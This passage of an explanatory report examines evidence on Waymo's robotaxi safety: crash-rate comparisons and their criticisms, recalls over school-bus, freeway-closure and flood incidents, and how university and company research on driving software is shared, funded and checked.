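The IIHS study is also a useful check because it handles reporting differently. Its three researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024, including doubtful ones. By this count, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The judgement is subjective, but it correlated with police involvement, which the reports mentioned in 68% of the crashes the researchers thought people would report and 16% of those they thought people wouldn't.

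### Criticisms of the comparison

**Empty cars.** A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes he compared and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had someone in it, so he estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

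Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the result, but it doesn't account for the extra miles robotaxis drive without passengers. If a robotaxi drives two miles in total for every mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction per mile driven is only a 64% reduction per mile with a passenger.

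The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog SF (2026) called this standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a deployment "safe". Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It compares its software with such a driver only in simulation.

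Waymo's study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, included a comparison with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older cars. It found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars. Professional drivers might be an even fairer comparison, but Waymo says no public data cover their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted this comparison early on, using figures for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, when Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles there.

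Waymo's cars may face easier driving than the human drivers they are compared with. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's adjustment for location should account for part of this difference. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. It also leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them.

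These objections don't seem strong enough to overturn the main finding that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do. The finding applies only to Waymo. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, but the researchers had no comparable mileage figures to calculate a crash rate. Other companies don't publish such figures either, and no national rule requires them to. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo supports a standard national reporting system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

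### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around such a bus. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six, according to The Straits Times. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

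Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing NHTSA's filing, reports that Waymo finished installing new software on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall on December 10. A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a safety defect that doesn't require the cars to visit a garage. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

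NHTSA opened a query into the fix on November 6, 2026. The query covers 2,895 cars and will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency knew of happened after November 17, 2025, but the query is not a finding against Waymo. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board is separately investigating how the cars behave around school buses.

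The later violations prove that the first fix didn't eliminate the problem, but it may still have made violations less frequent. The public filing doesn't show whether it did, because NHTSA withheld the total number of violations. For example, if there had been 10 violations in the two months before the fix and 15 in the ten months after it, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by 70%.

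Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026 is also weak evidence, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches the violation, and cars meet fewer stopped school buses when schools close for the summer. A count of how many stopped buses the cars met, and how many they wrongly passed, would be much better evidence. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 stopped buses without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars wrongly pass fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week and has cameras on every car, so it could probably collect that evidence fairly quickly.

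NHTSA says the original defect could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. This suggests but doesn't prove that the software had usually noticed the bus. It may have misread the lights or the stop arm, or had a poor rule for deciding when it could move again. It probably had some rule about school buses, since the cars did slow or stop. The violations after the fix suggest that Waymo hadn't tested the fix on a wide enough range of encounters, but some of these violations may have had a different cause.

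In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and requested help from a human remote assistant, then drove on after receiving a wrong answer. Accounts differ on what the assistant got wrong. According to one, the assistant told the car that the bus had no active signals. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary from the aggregator Head Topics, reports that the assistant mistakenly confirmed that no children were present.

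What to fix depends on which question the assistant was asked. If it was about signals, the assistant made a mistake. If it was about children, the question was badly chosen, because the duty to stop depends on the bus's signals even when no child is in sight. In both versions, the car acted on one person's wrong answer. The software could perhaps have kept the car from proceeding while its cameras still detected flashing lights, but it isn't clear from the public accounts what they detected. TÜV SÜD had audited Waymo's remote assistance the year before, but an audit of procedures can guarantee little about a single decision.

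### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, first in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. According to Head Topics, a car in Phoenix ignored a ramp-closure sign in early April 2026, and Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks. Waymo restricted freeway driving, but cars in the Bay Area still entered active construction lanes in May. Elliot Slade told CBS News that the Waymo he was riding in sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it.

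Waymo paused its freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company resumed the rides later in the year.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which police cars slow all the traffic behind them. One officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo.

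California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market the same day but still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, as the Associated Press' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports.

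Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. Its description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" is hard to accept, because three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, and the DMV points out that the November incidents followed both an earlier restriction and the corrective work after May.

CBS News describes the defect behind the June recall as a failure to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The perception system may have missed the cones and signs, or it may have detected them but the software didn't work out that together they closed the lane. The public evidence doesn't show which happened. The traffic break looks more like the second. The car tried to get past the patrol cars, so it had presumably detected them, but it apparently treated them as slow traffic.

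Of the three cases, this one is the clearest sign that Waymo hadn't tested a fix widely enough, although that is still an inference. Road crews can close a lane with a row of cones, a lorry carrying an arrow sign, or a barrier across a ramp, and can change the arrangement overnight. If engineers based their tests mainly on the closures in April and May, passing those tests would be weak evidence that the software could handle a new arrangement in November.

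The methods for preventing collisions might not catch this failure either. A checker like the Munich group's can accept a path into a closed lane if no other road user could get in the way during the next few seconds. Waymo's validation layer also checks traffic laws, but it can enforce a closure only if some part of the software has recognised it. A simulated test that counts collisions doesn't penalise a car for driving through a work zone without hitting anyone.

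### Flooded roads

In late April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of road. The system had detected that the water might be too deep, but the car slowed down without stopping, according to Head Topics. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. It also recalled more than 3,000 cars over a software fault that let some of them drive into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

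If the account from San Antonio is right, the software detected the danger but responded badly. Engineers may have required the car to slow down for standing water without requiring it to stop when the depth was uncertain. Or the requirement may have been adequate, but the planner may have assigned the risk too low a value to trigger a stop. Both explanations are inferences, and they may not apply to the cars in other cities. None of the reports mentions a remote assistant.

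Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a technical fix. This narrows the operational design domain instead of improving the driving. It is a sensible first step because it doesn't depend on the new software working, but it protects only against floods on roads already identified as high-risk.

### How fewer injuries and repeated violations fit together

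A fleet's injury rate adds up the contributions of every situation it meets:

injury crashes per mile = the sum, over all situations, of (encounters per mile) × (chance of a mistake) × (chance that the mistake injures someone)

Waymo's cars do very well in the situations that produce most injuries. Alcohol and phones don't impair their driving, and they are designed to keep to the speed limit and yield at junctions. Even if the cars often fail in a particular uncommon situation, those failures hardly affect the total number of injuries.

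In the last section's invented example, a car wrongly passed a school bus once every 250,000 miles. At that rate, the fleet would commit nearly 1,100 violations over 271.3 million miles. If one in 1,000 of them injured a child, they would add 0.004 injury crashes per million miles to a total of 0.67. Eliminating the fault would reduce the injury rate by 0.6%, far too little to detect in crash statistics.

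A fleet's violations also follow a different pattern from human drivers'. When one person passes a school bus because of a text message, the next driver may still stop. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them and will reappear whenever the same conditions do. That is probably why three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. But a successful correction also reaches every car.

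Waymo's crash comparison doesn't count traffic violations by its cars or by human drivers, so it can't show which behave better around school buses. Even if all 25 violations recorded by the schools in Austin and Atlanta ended without a collision, that wouldn't show the behaviour is safe, because the chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as 11%.

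## How do universities and company labs divide the research?

Most of the evidence about Waymo's cars comes from Waymo, while universities have done most of the published work on mathematical guarantees. Waymo began with engineers from university teams that had built driverless cars for races.

### From desert races to Waymo

In 2003, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a race for driverless vehicles across the desert. Chris Urmson, who worked on Carnegie Mellon University's entries, recounts what followed in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*. In 2004, no vehicle got farther than 7 miles along the 150-mile course. A year later several finished, and Stanford University's team won. The vehicles didn't have to handle moving traffic, and when Stanford's car overtook one of Carnegie Mellon's, the Carnegie Mellon car was paused. The 2007 race, held on a former air force base,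 added moving vehicles and some traffic rules. Six vehicles completed the 60 miles, and Carnegie Mellon won ahead of Stanford.

Google started its project in January 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that Urmson joined while on leave from the university. Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on Stanford's cars, is now one of Waymo's two chief executives. Google said it had hired some of the best engineers from the races, according to socalTECH's *Google Unveils Self-Driving Car Effort* (2010).

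Urmson also wrote that Google's technology built on many themes from the races, including detailed maps and machine learning. In this case, both the people and the ideas moved from universities to a company. Google's project became Waymo, a separate company under Alphabet, in December 2016.

Once the work had commercial value, engineers could no longer share it freely. In February 2017, Waymo sued Uber, alleging that former Google employees had taken thousands of confidential files with them. Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information, but maintained that it had received no trade secrets.

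### What each side publishes

Waymo's machine-learning researchers publish papers on perception, prediction and simulation. For example, Waymo (2022) presented a paper on compressing lidar data at a computer vision conference. Waymo's safety researchers write about crash rates, models of human drivers and release decisions. The paper by Schwall and colleagues on 6.1 million miles of Waymo's driving around Phoenix is typical in that Waymo's staff assessed their own company's system.

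University groups working on formal guarantees make a different kind of claim:

| | University work on guarantees | Waymo's crash studies |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | The car causes no collision while the assumptions hold | The fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
| Main evidence | Proofs, simulations and a few test drives | Crash reports and miles driven |
| What outsiders can check | The proof, and often the code | The crash counts and the calculation |
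| What remains uncertain | Whether the assumptions hold in real traffic | Why the software works, and whether the next release will |

Universities and companies collaborate on some projects. Waymo developed its ReD driver model with Delft University of Technology, and NVIDIA worked with Stanford and the University of Southern California on the calibrated monitor for planned paths.

### Researchers who moved

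As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Jaime Fernández Fisac worked on reachability and collision avoidance and was part of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *Jaime Fernandez Fisac* describes research on how a robot can account for uncertainty to keep a safety guarantee while it learns. According to Princeton CITP's *Jaime Fernández Fisac*, he worked on safety and interaction at Waymo from 2019 to 2020 and now directs the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton.

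Jaime Fernández Fisac writes on his web page that he pioneered approaches to interaction planning at Waymo that "continue to shape how autonomous vehicles share the road today". This is his own description of his influence, and it doesn't name a method or a product. It also doesn't show that Waymo's validation layer computes reachable sets.

Christian Pek held posts at BMW and the Technical University of Munich at the same time, which probably made it easier to test the Munich checker in a BMW. The Munich group also worked with Ford. The university's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes a plan to use the same kind of fail-safe check on trajectories from a planner called Virtual Driver, but it reports no results and no use of the checker in Ford's cars.

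Karen Leung wrote a Stanford dissertation on formal methods for robots, including ways to build logic into machine learning, and then joined NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research group. Leung's public profile doesn't connect the dissertation to a product.

These moves show that companies wanted people who understood formal methods. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies also adopted the methods without seeing how the onboard checkers work.

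### Shared data and simulators

Waymo has released some of its recordings since 2019 as the Waymo Open Dataset. By March 2025, over 53,000 researchers had used it, and more than 4,000 papers had cited it or used it as a benchmark, according to Waymo (2025). The part that records how road users move contains 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, or about 574 hours. That is a lot of data for a university, but very little compared with Waymo's own driving. If its cars average 20 mph, they had spent more than 20,000 times as long driving without a human driver by June 2026.

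Most of this driving is uneventful, so *WOD-E2E* (2025) added 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. Eight cameras recorded each segment.

The licence from Waymo (2025) makes the data free for non-commercial research but prohibits using a model trained on it to operate a vehicle or help operate one. The ban seems to cover a university's own test car. If so, researchers could develop a planner on Waymo's recordings but would need a different licence to test it on a road.

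In return, users agree not to sue Waymo for infringing their rights in anything they develop with the data. If a doctoral student uses the recordings to invent and patent a better pedestrian detector, Waymo can use the invention without paying, but the student can't sell the trained detector.

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a public simulator that Waymo and Google DeepMind built around these recordings. It replays the first second of a scene, then lets an outside researcher's planner drive. The other cars can follow their recorded paths, adjusting their speed to avoid the vehicle in front, or users can supply their own models of how those cars behave. A scene takes about 0.06 seconds to run on a graphics processor, versus 10 on an ordinary processor, so researchers can train a planner on a very large number of scenes.

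Waymax doesn't simulate cameras or lidar, so it can't test perception. Its default settings also suit ordinary driving better than emergencies. It marks any acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² as physically infeasible, a limit that Fu and colleagues based on how the recording car drove. A planner that braked at 8 m/s² to avoid a child would exceed the limit, even though many cars can brake that hard on a dry road. Users can change the limit.

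Fu and colleagues also found that planners trained by reinforcement learning can overfit to the simulated drivers. This finding supports the concern that software may learn to exploit a simulator's errors, and it is useful that Waymo's own researchers published it.

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* invites outside teams to model the other road users in driving simulations. Each entry must keep its traffic model separate from its model of the self-driving car, so that someone could test a different car with the same traffic model. Entrants run the simulations themselves and upload only the resulting movements, so the organisers rely on written reports to check that entries follow this rule. The organisers keep secret how 44,920 test scenes actually ended, which makes it harder to tune a model to the answers.

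Waymo is not holding formal challenges in 2026, according to its *Challenges*, but its leaderboards remain open and researchers still use them. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a realism score of 0.7145 from the test server. A model in which each road user moves at a constant velocity scores 0.3985.

With all these resources, outsiders can test their own software on Waymo's data, but they can't test Waymo's software.

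### CommonRoad and Mcity

The Technical University of Munich runs CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios for comparing planners. Wuersching, Mascetta and colleagues list free tools that check whether a car could physically follow a path, compute the set of states a vehicle could reach, and measure how dangerous a situation is. A researcher can use these tools to repeat another group's test with the same scenario, vehicle model and scoring rule.

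CommonRoad also holds an annual competition. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Results of the 2024 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles* that researchers otherwise rarely compare planners on standard tests. Entrants submit their planner, and the organisers run it on their own server, according to CommonRoad's *Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles 2024* (2024). Running the planner gives the organisers better evidence than uploaded movements would, because they can see how the software responds. However, the result applies only to the submitted planner, not to the software in a commercial car.

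Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, lets outsiders control a real car. It belongs to a public-private partnership led by the university. The University of Michigan's *$5M to enable remote, next-generation autonomous vehicle testing at Mcity* (2022) announced a $5.1 million grant from the federal National Science Foundation to open the track to remote users.

Mcity's *Get Remote Access* describes the first trial. A planner running at Purdue University, about 250 miles away, sent its decisions to a car on the track as the car drove among virtual vehicles. The connection delay was "on the edge of acceptable", but the Purdue team used the results to make the car brake more smoothly. Researchers at Texas A&M tested depth perception on simulated camera images of the track. A University of Washington team tested a system that coordinates cars with traffic lights.

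The Purdue and Washington teams have no test track of their own, so remote access lets them run experiments they could not otherwise do safely. It can't give them anything like a fleet's mileage, though. A few drives with one car can expose a fault in a planner but provide almost no evidence about rare crashes.

### Joint projects and who pays for them

In Germany, competing companies have developed testing methods together, partly with public money:

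| Project | Aim | Partners | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | Test Level 3 systems for motorways | 17 | €34.5 million, including €16.3 million from the economics ministry |
| SET Level | Extend the simulation methods beyond motorways | 20 | Economics ministry support |
| VVM | Show that a system is safe in city traffic | 21 | Economics ministry support |
| ATLAS-L4 | Build a driverless truck for motorways | 12 | €59.1 million in total, with economics ministry support |

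PEGASUS ran from January 2016 to June 2019, according to the German Aerospace Center's *PEGASUS*. BASt's *Project for the establishment of generally accepted quality criteria, tools and methods* reports that the ministry paid 47% of the project's budget. The partners presumably covered most of the rest. SET Level planned to release its methods and models as an open-source tool, according to Fraunhofer LBF's *Simulation-based development and testing makes Level 4 and 5 vehicles particularly safe*.

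VVM (Verification and Validation Methods) extended PEGASUS to a city junction. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains the method in three steps. Engineers first look for combinations of circumstances that make city traffic dangerous, so that they can concentrate on those scenarios. They then use the findings to write a safety concept for the whole vehicle and its parts, and finally test that concept using both simulation and real driving. A supplier could then test a new sensor separately instead of repeating road tests with the complete car.

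DLR's *New development standard for safe automated driving* (2023) describes the result of a project led by Bosch and BMW as the first standard of its kind in the world. DLR was a partner in the project, so this isn't an independent assessment. The partners produced a shared way to argue that a car is safe, but each company still has to supply evidence about its own car.

The ATLAS-L4 project built a vehicle. Fraunhofer AISEC's *ATLAS L4 conclusion* lists truck maker MAN, two technical universities and the testing company TÜV SÜD among the project's partners.

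Company research can end without much warning. Uber closed its self-driving truck unit in 2018 and agreed to sell the rest of its self-driving business to Aurora in 2020. In 2019, Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, promised Carnegie Mellon $15 million over five years for a research centre, but the company shut down in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Published papers remain available after such closures, but outsiders may never see unpublished test results, including evidence about why a system failed.

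### What companies keep private

Outsiders can't run Waymo's production software or its full simulator, and they don't know the targets a release must meet. They also lack its near-miss data, which would help them judge a new release much sooner than crash counts can.

Suppose there are 100 near misses for every injury crash. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would then correspond to about 18,300 near misses. A release that had driven 5% of the miles would have had about nine injury crashes and 915 near misses. By chance alone, the crash count would typically vary by three, or a third, and the near-miss count by 30, or 3%. Waymo could therefore use near misses to detect that a release was 10% worse than the last one, which an outsider could not do by counting injury crashes.

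Waymo has understandable reasons not to publish all of this. Video of near misses would show members of the public, and competitors could learn from its software. These reasons are weaker for summary statistics, such as near misses per million miles, although companies would first have to agree on what counts as a near miss.

Companies also keep private how often remote staff help their cars. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office began investigating seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. It sent them 14 questions about remote assistance, and all seven refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to Carrier Management (2026). Markey told NHTSA that this raises questions about how autonomous the cars really are.

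Frequent help wouldn't make the cars unsafe, but the crash record reflects the software and its human assistants together. If a company doubled its fleet without hiring more assistants, cars might wait longer for answers, and the past crash rate might no longer be a good guide to future safety. Waymo says that its software stays in control and doesn't rely solely on what an assistant tells it. In the Austin school bus incident, however, a car drove on after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

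### Can outsiders rely on company research?

Waymo can do research that no university could afford. Its cars encounter rare events often enough to measure them, and its engineers can compare a simulation with what the same software did on a road. Waymo's road testing, for example, exposed gaps in its collision avoidance scenarios. University groups have no comparable fleet, and without company data a study of robotaxi safety would have little to analyse.

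The main objection is that the authors work for the company whose product they assess, and the company can choose which results to release. Suppose a company's cars are exactly as safe as human drivers, and it checks 20 independent measures. If each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better through luck, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The company could publish that result, leave out the other 19, and mislead everyone without a false statement.

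Selective release probably doesn't explain Waymo's main result, since serious injuries, airbag crashes and all injury crashes fell by more than 80%. Waymo also says it publishes its human benchmarks and methods before it uses them, which makes it harder to pick a favourable comparison afterwards. Selective release is a bigger concern for results Waymo has published little about, such as its scores in the San Francisco collision tests or the share of stopped school buses its cars passed.

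Waymo's defenders can point out that its main crash studies were peer reviewed and published in journals. Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025) contrasted this with Tesla, whose occasional safety reports contained little data and had not appeared in scientific journals. But reviewers don't normally rerun a study, so when a paper depends on Waymo's simulator, they can judge the method but have to trust the output.

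Open data is a stronger answer for crash rates. Waymo publishes files listing its miles by location, the federal report number of each crash, and the figures for human drivers in each small area, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Companies must report these crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate if a report looks inconsistent, so hiding one would be risky. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) also explains changes in method and links to earlier versions of the data.

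The IIHS, which insurers fund, reached a similar result in a study that used its own method for deciding which crashes to count. Waymo lists the institute as a research partner, but the study is still the best outside support for Waymo's crash figures.

Outside audits add less. TÜV SÜD checked Waymo's procedures, partly against guidance from an industry group. When Waymo announced the review of its work with emergency responders, Favarò, its head of safety best practices, said the company had spent years informing such practices. Waymo may therefore have helped shape some of the guidance the auditors used. That would make the audits less independent than they sound, though it is normal in a new industry, where the companies have most of the expertise.

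University research isn't fully independent either. Munich researchers worked with BMW and Ford, and Fisac has received a research award from Google. Academics also assess their own inventions, as Pek and Althoff did when they decided which of their checker's interventions were justified. But other researchers can usually repeat university work with public tools, while nobody outside Waymo can repeat its simulations.

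An outside body could test Waymo's software without obtaining a copy. It could write new scenarios, keep them secret until the day of the test, and watch Waymo run them on the company's own computers. CommonRoad's competition already separates the people who write the software from those who run the test. Waymo would still control the simulator, so the outside body would also need to repeat some scenarios with a real car on a track.
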